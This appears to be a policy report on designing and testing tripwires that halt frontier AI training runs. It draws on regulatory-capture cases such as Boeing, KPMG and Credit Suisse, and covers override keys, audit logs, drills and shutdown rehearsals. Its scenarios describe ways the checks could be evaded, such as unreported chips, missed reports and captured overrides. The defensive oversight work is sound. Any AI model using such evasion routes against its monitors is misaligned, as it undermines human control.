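The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers perform safety checks on their own aircraft on its behalf, instead of seeking those checks from the agency (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). The checkers are on the manufacturer's payroll, so the developer and the auditor are partly the same organisation. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did this work reported feeling potential undue pressure.

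Boeing's 737 MAX had a new program, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the program more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the company's safety assessments of it until after the first crash, in October 2018. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346.

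The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the two crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Whistleblowers began contacting the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2019, weeks after the second crash. The committee's staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots while the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again. They also thought senior FAA officials might have obstructed an inspector general's review. The FAA replied that the staff's report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

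The problem continued after it was exposed. Five years after the second 737 MAX crash, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure inside Boeing's factories. A tripwire that let a developer's staff sign for the auditor would put the developer and the auditor in coalition from the start.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

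The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on those inspections, and he took confidential files with him. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

Sweet helped a friend at the PCAOB, Cynthia Holder, get a job at KPMG, and she sent him a confidential document before she left the PCAOB. In March 2016 another PCAOB inspector, Jeffrey Wada, who was angry at missing a promotion, phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. The SEC does not describe a bribe in either case.

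KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits, but its staff could still edit the supporting papers for 45 days. A team reviewed the papers for seven of the banks and suggested changes. In that year's inspection, the board did not criticize the firm's work on general loan-loss allowances, where KPMG had often done badly, and singled out two of the audits for praise. After the scheme came to light, the board inspected ten other bank audits instead and found problems in six.

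The scheme worked while few people knew about it. In 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits, and Sweet began warning the partners in charge of them. One partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached management, which told the board.

KPMG has since cut the editing period to two days, but a safer system would not let the firm edit at all. Logging a commitment to the audit papers on the day of the report would have made any later change obvious. For a tripwire, the oversight body should choose its back-checks at random only after the evaluator's result and a commitment to its transcripts are in the log, so that there is no list to steal beforehand.

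### Credit Suisse and its supervisors

In 2017 FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, granted Credit Suisse a "regulatory filter" that let the bank's parent company count capital that a coming change in accounting rules would have removed. FINMA expected the filter to add about 8 billion Swiss francs, but it added 15.3 billion when the bank first used it in 2019.

According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the parent company's capital ratio without the filter would have fallen from 10 percent in late 2019 to 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. With the filter, the company seemed to have enough capital until the end, and FINMA did not have to order it to raise more. The legal minimum would have worked as a tripwire if capital had been measured accurately, but the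 regulator had changed the measurement. The government arranged an emergency takeover by UBS in March 2023.

Several parties had part of the truth:

- The Swiss National Bank had reservations about the filter when FINMA consulted it.
- An audit firm working for FINMA found that the bank had substantially overvalued its holdings. FINMA responded with a limit that had only an indirect effect.
- Swiss banks choose and pay their own auditors. The overseer of those auditors did not make its first special inspection over Credit Suisse until after the takeover.
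- FINMA and the overseer each thought that the other was responsible for certain areas.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee describes a political climate in which Switzerland tried not to adopt strict rules before other financial centres did, so that its large banks could compete. Pressure on FINMA grew, and its chair resigned in the middle of his second term.

This was not a conspiracy, and the committee considered the filter lawful, though inappropriate. In a press release, the Swiss Parliament (2024) attributed the crisis to years of mismanagement at the bank and said the committee had found no misconduct by the authorities that caused it. FINMA (2024) said it understood the criticism of the filter and welcomed the proposal to give it more powers. Those would have helped FINMA with some of its problems, but it could already have refused the filter.

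### Influence over AI rules

The best direct evidence on AI companies comes from interviews. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences American policy. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15), advocacy such as lobbying (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Seven mentioned the industry's status, which can lead officials to adopt its outlook.

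Agenda-setting and control of information would both work against a tripwire, since a regulator that learns about AI mostly from developers may accept their view of which thresholds are reasonable. Bribery was not among the main concerns of the experts interviewed. The interviews show which channels of influence experts worry about, but not how much those channels changed any rule.

American regulators have also become easier for the president to pressure. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the ruling as an attempt to clarify who answers for government decisions. In a tripwire design, two federal agencies should usually count as one party, because a president who wants a release to go ahead can replace the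 heads of both.

### Which remedies break which coalitions

| Remedy | Coalition it breaks | Coalition it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A developer and an assessor with an advance deal | A small field where everyone knows everyone |
| Rotation | A developer and an assessor who have grown close | Successive assessors who all want jobs at the developer |
| Whistleblower rewards and protection | Any coalition with many insiders | A few loyal people; people who see nothing wrong |
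| Leniency for the first to confess | A few parties who know they broke the law | Tacit collusion |
| Rival jurisdictions | A developer and its own government | Governments that rely on the same test or want the same result |
| Public witnesses | All four parties, if they try to rewrite the log | Anyone who keeps a result out of the log |
| Private rights to sue | A developer and a passive regulator | Any coalition that keeps the public ignorant |

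American bank supervision provides good evidence for rotating assessors. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. A lenient examiner therefore matters less if a stricter one is coming next. But rotation only helps if the new assessor makes a fresh assessment. When Credit Suisse changed its audit firm in 2021, the body overseeing auditors did not think a comprehensive inspection was necessary.

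Rewards seem to make insiders more willing to talk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. A tripwire law could offer similar rewards and give insiders at least two places to report, one of them abroad, so that a captured regulator cannot suppress a report.

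Protection from retaliation matters as much as money to people who want to stay in the field. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's factories, where any worker may pull a cord to stop production without fear of punishment.

Leniency makes conspirators race to confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically spared the first company to report a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A tripwire law could let the first party to confess keep its licence and avoid the fine, as long as it hands over the evidence. It should offer this to each party only once, or a developer could break the rules repeatedly and escape punishment each time by confessing. Leniency would not have helped with the Swiss filter, because the filter was lawful.

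Rival jurisdictions helped in the Boeing case, but only after two crashes. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certification, so having several regulators added little independent checking. A foreign agency that holds a key should therefore run or commission its own tests.

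Rival enforcers can be useful within one country too. In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) warn that a lone enforcer is a single point of failure, because it can quietly drop a case and the confidentiality that protects investigations also hides regulatory capture. They propose several competing agencies, an office to monitor them, and, for the worst violations, penalties that no agency can bargain away. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the competitors should include state agencies, because rival federal agencies answer to the same president.

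Public witnesses can only protect information they understand. Credit Suisse's parent company published the size of its filter, but in a form that outsiders could hardly follow. A tripwire log should show every adjusted result beside the unadjusted one. Private lawsuits depend on the same information. A developer could also settle with the first person to sue and demand silence, so the law should require the parties to publish any settlement.

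None of these remedies reliably breaks a small coalition whose members honestly believe the danger is exaggerated and whose government agrees. The best defence is probably to give keys to people who are likely to disagree. The Swiss National Bank doubted the filter in 2017, but FINMA only had to consult the bank. The bank could have blocked the filter if its signature had been required.

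## Testing a complete design before relying on it

Even when the right people hold its keys, a tripwire can fail because a certificate has expired or an alert goes to someone who has left the organization. Designers can find some of these faults by working through the whole design on paper, but they will find others only by triggering the tripwire on purpose.

### A design for one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 87 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster passes 10²⁶ operations on day 29 and finishes at 3 × 10²⁶. An illustrative tripwire for this run has seven parts:

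- Computation trigger. At every 10²⁶ operations, the developer gives the outside evaluator a checkpoint to test.
- Capability trigger. The evaluator makes the 60 attempts of the cyberattack rule and has 14 days to report. One complete attack meets the threshold.
- Missed-report alarm. The developer's signed computation total is due every midnight. If it is three days late, the threshold counts as met.
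- Log. Two operators each run a log and issue a new tree head every hour. Three of four witnesses must sign it.
- Metering. Each chip signs its own count, and the total stays attached to the checkpoint. Until tamper-resistant meters are on sale, the auditor checks debugging counters against bills and power use.
- Override. Any three of five holders can grant one for 30 days. The holders are the developer's chief executive, a monitoring organisation based abroad, a domestic audit firm drawn by lot, the national regulator and another country's AI security institute.
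- Consequence. The model clause applies to training as well as release. When permission ends, the developer has six hours to save a checkpoint and stop. It may never release or use a model built with computation it did after that.

The table follows one alarm, starting at 10 a.m. on the day the model first completes the attack.

| Hour | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model completes the attack in one attempt | The evaluator's software |
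| 1 | The result and a commitment to the transcript reach both logs | The evaluator's software |
| 2 | Witnesses sign the new tree heads, and all five key holders get an alert | Witnesses and monitor |
| 12 | Staff finish reading the transcript and sign the result | Evaluator |
| 14 | Permission ends at midnight | Nobody |
| 20 | The run has stopped | Developer |
| 24 | An extra meter reading confirms that the count has stopped rising | Monitor |
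| 134 | A public notice is due; if it is missing, the auditor publishes one | Regulator |

The cluster does about 1 percent of the whole run in those first 20 hours. The wait before hour 0 can be much longer, because checkpoints come 29 days apart and the evaluator has 14 days to test each one. A capability that appears just after a checkpoint could go unnoticed for six weeks. Testing twice as often would cut that to about four weeks, which would save far more time than responding faster after the alarm.

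The tripwire takes longer to stop a training run when the developer stops sending reports than when it reports a bad score. After its last report, the developer could train for another 102 hours before the run is stopped, completing about 5 percent of the planned run in that time.

### Five scenarios on paper

Suppose first that the developer stops reporting on day 35. The monitor's software raises an alert when the first midnight report is missed, and anyone who reads the log can see the gap. Chips that report nothing count as running at full speed, which brings the next test forward, and permission ends three days later. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company must then cut it off. If the developer owns the data centre, it can carry on until a court intervenes, and outsiders might not find out if it uses the resulting model internally.

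An auditor can do less visible damage by softening a finding. Suppose the audit firm finds 8,000 unlisted chips in the data centre but reports only "minor inventory discrepancies". No alarm goes off, and only the firm and the developer know about the chips unless this audit is among the fifth chosen at random for another team to repeat. Those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations during the run, a quarter of the amount that triggers a test. The audit form should ask for the number of chips listed and the number found, so that a firm hiding chips would have to lie outright instead of using an arguable word like "minor".

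This scenario could occur without a bribe. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes METR staff member Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. A panel advising California's governor has recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning their work directly.

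If the regulator declines to act after a complete attack, the model clause ends permission without the regulator, and everyone who follows the log knows about both the attack and the regulator's inaction. The design is again weakest against a developer with its own data centre, which could finish most of an 87-day run before a judge ruled.

The design itself is vulnerable to a government that orders an override. The president can replace the head of the regulator, the developer wants to continue, and the audit firm may have government contracts to lose. Their three signatures make the override lawful, and they can renew it every 30 days. The two foreign holders and the public would learn of it at once but couldn't prevent it. A reset would be even easier, since the model clause requires only the auditor and the regulator to approve it after an outside test.

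The fix is to require at least one foreign holder's signature for any override or reset. The two foreign holders could then block an override or reset if both refused to sign, but neither could block it alone. A government that accepted this condition could still repeal the law or use emergency powers, and the log would only record that the run had continued without permission.

In the last scenario, the tripwire stops the run by mistake. The evaluator's software counts a partial attack as a complete one, and a tired reader signs the result. The run stops at hour 20, and the developer asks for its hearing. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $7.2 million a day, so waiting a week for the panel would cost about $50 million. The substitute evaluator could instead reread the disputed transcript within a day and give the panel its answer. The log would show both the error and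 the correction. Even so, people would find the next alarm easier to dismiss, and the developer could tell the legislature how much the mistake cost.

### Drills and planted events

An announced drill shows whether the procedure can work when everyone is ready. The cheapest version is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies run these regularly. It also recommends reviewing real incidents without assigning blame, so that the people closest to a mistake will describe it honestly. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are running scenarios of a runaway AI. Such exercises can help a company a great deal, but outsiders can't rely on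 them unless an independent observer reports what went wrong.

Unannounced drills are a harder test. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had procedures and training, and they presumably did better when they knew an inspector was watching.

A developer facing a real alarm could also claim it was a drill. To prevent this, the oversight body that assigns evaluators should log a sealed commitment to each drill's plan beforehand. Staff treat every alarm as real until the body opens the commitment, and an alarm with no matching commitment is real. In the design above, the body would open the commitment between hour 12 and hour 14, after the evaluator has signed and before permission ends.

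A planted event is a harmless fake that ought to raise an alarm. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. For a tripwire, the oversight body could slip a recording of a successful attack on a simulated network into a batch of transcripts to test whether the evaluator's staff read carefully. It could also arrange for one day's total to go missing to test whether the alarm reaches all five holders. Nothing bad should happen if everyone misses the plant, so it should never be a live attack or a real gap in protection.

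A few successful tests are weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. If it catches 12 planted events out of 12, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would have to catch about 60 in a row to lower that upper bound to 5 percent.

A second auditor could find signs of the 8,000 unlisted chips by comparing the meter totals with the electricity bill. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips use 108 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, and the unlisted chips would add another 8.6. A chip's power use varies with its workload, so the rule should state in advance how large a gap needs an explanation. The oversight body can test this step too, by asking the data centre's owner to hold back a day of readings and seeing whether the auditor asks for them.

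### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

Drills usually end before anything stops, so they don't test the most important part, the stop itself. Perez points out that company frameworks and existing rules on stopping AI depend on someone being able to stop it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, commits the company to halt development at a critical threshold.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's panel would go further and have developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down,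 which is much better evidence than a written assurance.

The parties first have to agree on what a shutdown will stop. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving this dangerously unclear. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had a usable definition. According to Perez, it defined a full shutdown as covering the training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled.

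A training run is a good subject for a rehearsal because nobody depends on the model yet. A full rehearsal could go like this:

1. The oversight body logs the plan, and the monitor sends the stop order to whoever controls the cluster.
2. The developer saves a checkpoint and stops. An outside observer times this and checks the meters and the power supply.
3. Two holders sign a mock override, which the system must reject. Then three domestic holders sign one, and the system must reject that too.
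4. The evaluator runs a short test, and the holders sign a reset.
5. The developer restarts from the saved checkpoint. The observer checks its hash and confirms that the tripwire is ready to go off again.

If this takes 12 hours, the idle chips cost $3.6 million, or about 0.6 percent of the computing bill for the run.

The person or organisation that can carry out a stop may be outside the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues call them the intervention owner, and advise officials to work out beforehand how to reach them and how to verify that the stop has worked. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single contact for executing a pause. That saves time in an emergency, but a tripwire also needs a deputy, or one person could disable it by not responding. The same proposal has technical teams present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is tolerable,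 to the board before training resumes. In the tripwire design, they should also present it to the other key holders.

Some stops are too disruptive to rehearse in full. Colgan and colleagues describe six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system out of control, from closer monitoring to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid. Developers and data-centre operators can practise the milder ones. But nobody is likely to black out a working data centre for practice, and a developer can't rehearse stopping copies on machines it doesn't control. Process plants have the same difficulty. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) notes that creating a real upset to test a safety system is often infeasible or even dangerous.

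### How often to test

A fault that appears the day after a drill stays hidden until the next one. Safety engineers estimate how much this matters with a short formula:

average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

If a tripwire has λ hidden failures a year and is tested every T years, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time, because a failure can begin at any point between two tests and so goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. At 0.2 hidden failures a year, yearly tests leave the tripwire out of action 10 percent of the time, or about 36 days a year. Quarterly tests reduce this to 2.5 percent, and monthly tests to about 0.8 percent, or three days.

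The formula is accurate only when the result is small. For yearly tests, the exact figure is 9.4 percent, which is close enough to the formula's result. With five years between tests, the formula gives 50 percent, but the exact figure is 37 percent.

Frequently testing one part of a system doesn't make up for neglecting another. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, analyzes a shutdown valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. With a full test every four years, the valve is unavailable 3.2 percent of the time. Adding a partial test every three months finds some faults earlier and reduces this to 1.5 percent. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4 percent, because only the full test every four years finds the remaining faults.

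A tripwire with good drills and no rehearsals has the same weakness. Suppose that of 0.2 failures per year, 0.15 affect the measurements, log and alerts, and 0.05 affect the stop. With monthly drills and a yearly rehearsal, the tripwire is unavailable about 3.1 percent of the time, and failures of the stop account for 2.5 percentage points of that. Without rehearsals, the chance that the stop has silently failed reaches 22 percent after five years.

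HSE also advises testing much more often than real emergencies occur, so that a test finds any fault first. As a rule of thumb, the number of real emergencies per year multiplied by the test interval in years should be far below one. If a developer expects a real alarm every two years, yearly rehearsals give 0.5, which is too high, while quarterly rehearsals give 0.125. A developer with frequent alarms needs frequent rehearsals, although a real stop can replace a rehearsal if somebody observes and times it.

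These figures are optimistic. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that the simple formula assumes that test conditions match a real emergency, that the test reveals every hidden failure without causing new ones, and that repairs are perfect. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. The first is especially doubtful for a tripwire, because people in a drill don't stand to lose $2 billion, as they might in a real emergency.

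Nobody knows the true failure rate of an AI tripwire. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds only limited use of established safety engineering in frontier AI. The failure rate of 0.2 is therefore an assumption. One developer would need about 15 years of tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was no higher. Ten developers that used the same design and shared their results could show this in 18 months.

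An internal audit team could run the monthly drills while outsiders observe a random sample. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a team could check override controls, escalation and incident response, and report directly to the board. The paper found little evidence that anyone now provides this kind of assurance across a whole frontier company.

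### A checklist for someone else's tripwire

In September President Trump said of dangerous AI systems that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Rosenbacke and colleagues consider an untested stop "a claim, not a fact". They propose judging such reassurances by whether they include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation.

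| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider reproduce the trigger? | A second party's result for the same model version | The developer's summary of its own test |
| What happens if a report never arrives? | A rule that treats silence as a met threshold, and a drill in which it worked | A reminder |
| Can anyone rewrite the record? | Tree heads signed by witnesses the developer doesn't control | An internal database |
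| Does it cover all the computation? | A chip list that the auditor has matched with sales records, bills and power use | A total from the developer |
| Who can override or reset it? | The holders' names, employers and countries, and every past override with its reasons | "Senior leadership" |
| What follows if every official does nothing? | The clause in the statute or contract | A power that an official may use |
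| Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the assessors? | Their contracts, and a log of refused requests for access | A statement that they are independent |
| How long does it take from signal to stop? | Logged times from the latest unannounced drill | A flow chart |
| When did somebody last test each part? | Dates, the faults they found and proof of repair | A certificate for the whole system |
| How does work restart? | Written conditions and an observed restart | "When it is safe" |
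| Has anyone ever exercised the stop? | An observer's signed report, with the date and the meter readings | A description of the process |

A test record with a few faults and repairs is more convincing than a spotless one, which may only mean that the tests were easy. The number of stops is also a poor measure, because many stops can result from vigilant supervision or careless earlier work. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to measure how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

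Real events can supply part of the evidence. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that it could withdraw a public model from all its users, but it did not test a tripwire, because no agreed rule governed the withdrawal. If nobody has ever tried a developer's stop, the developer can still answer the last question honestly by saying "no" and giving the date planned for the first rehearsal.
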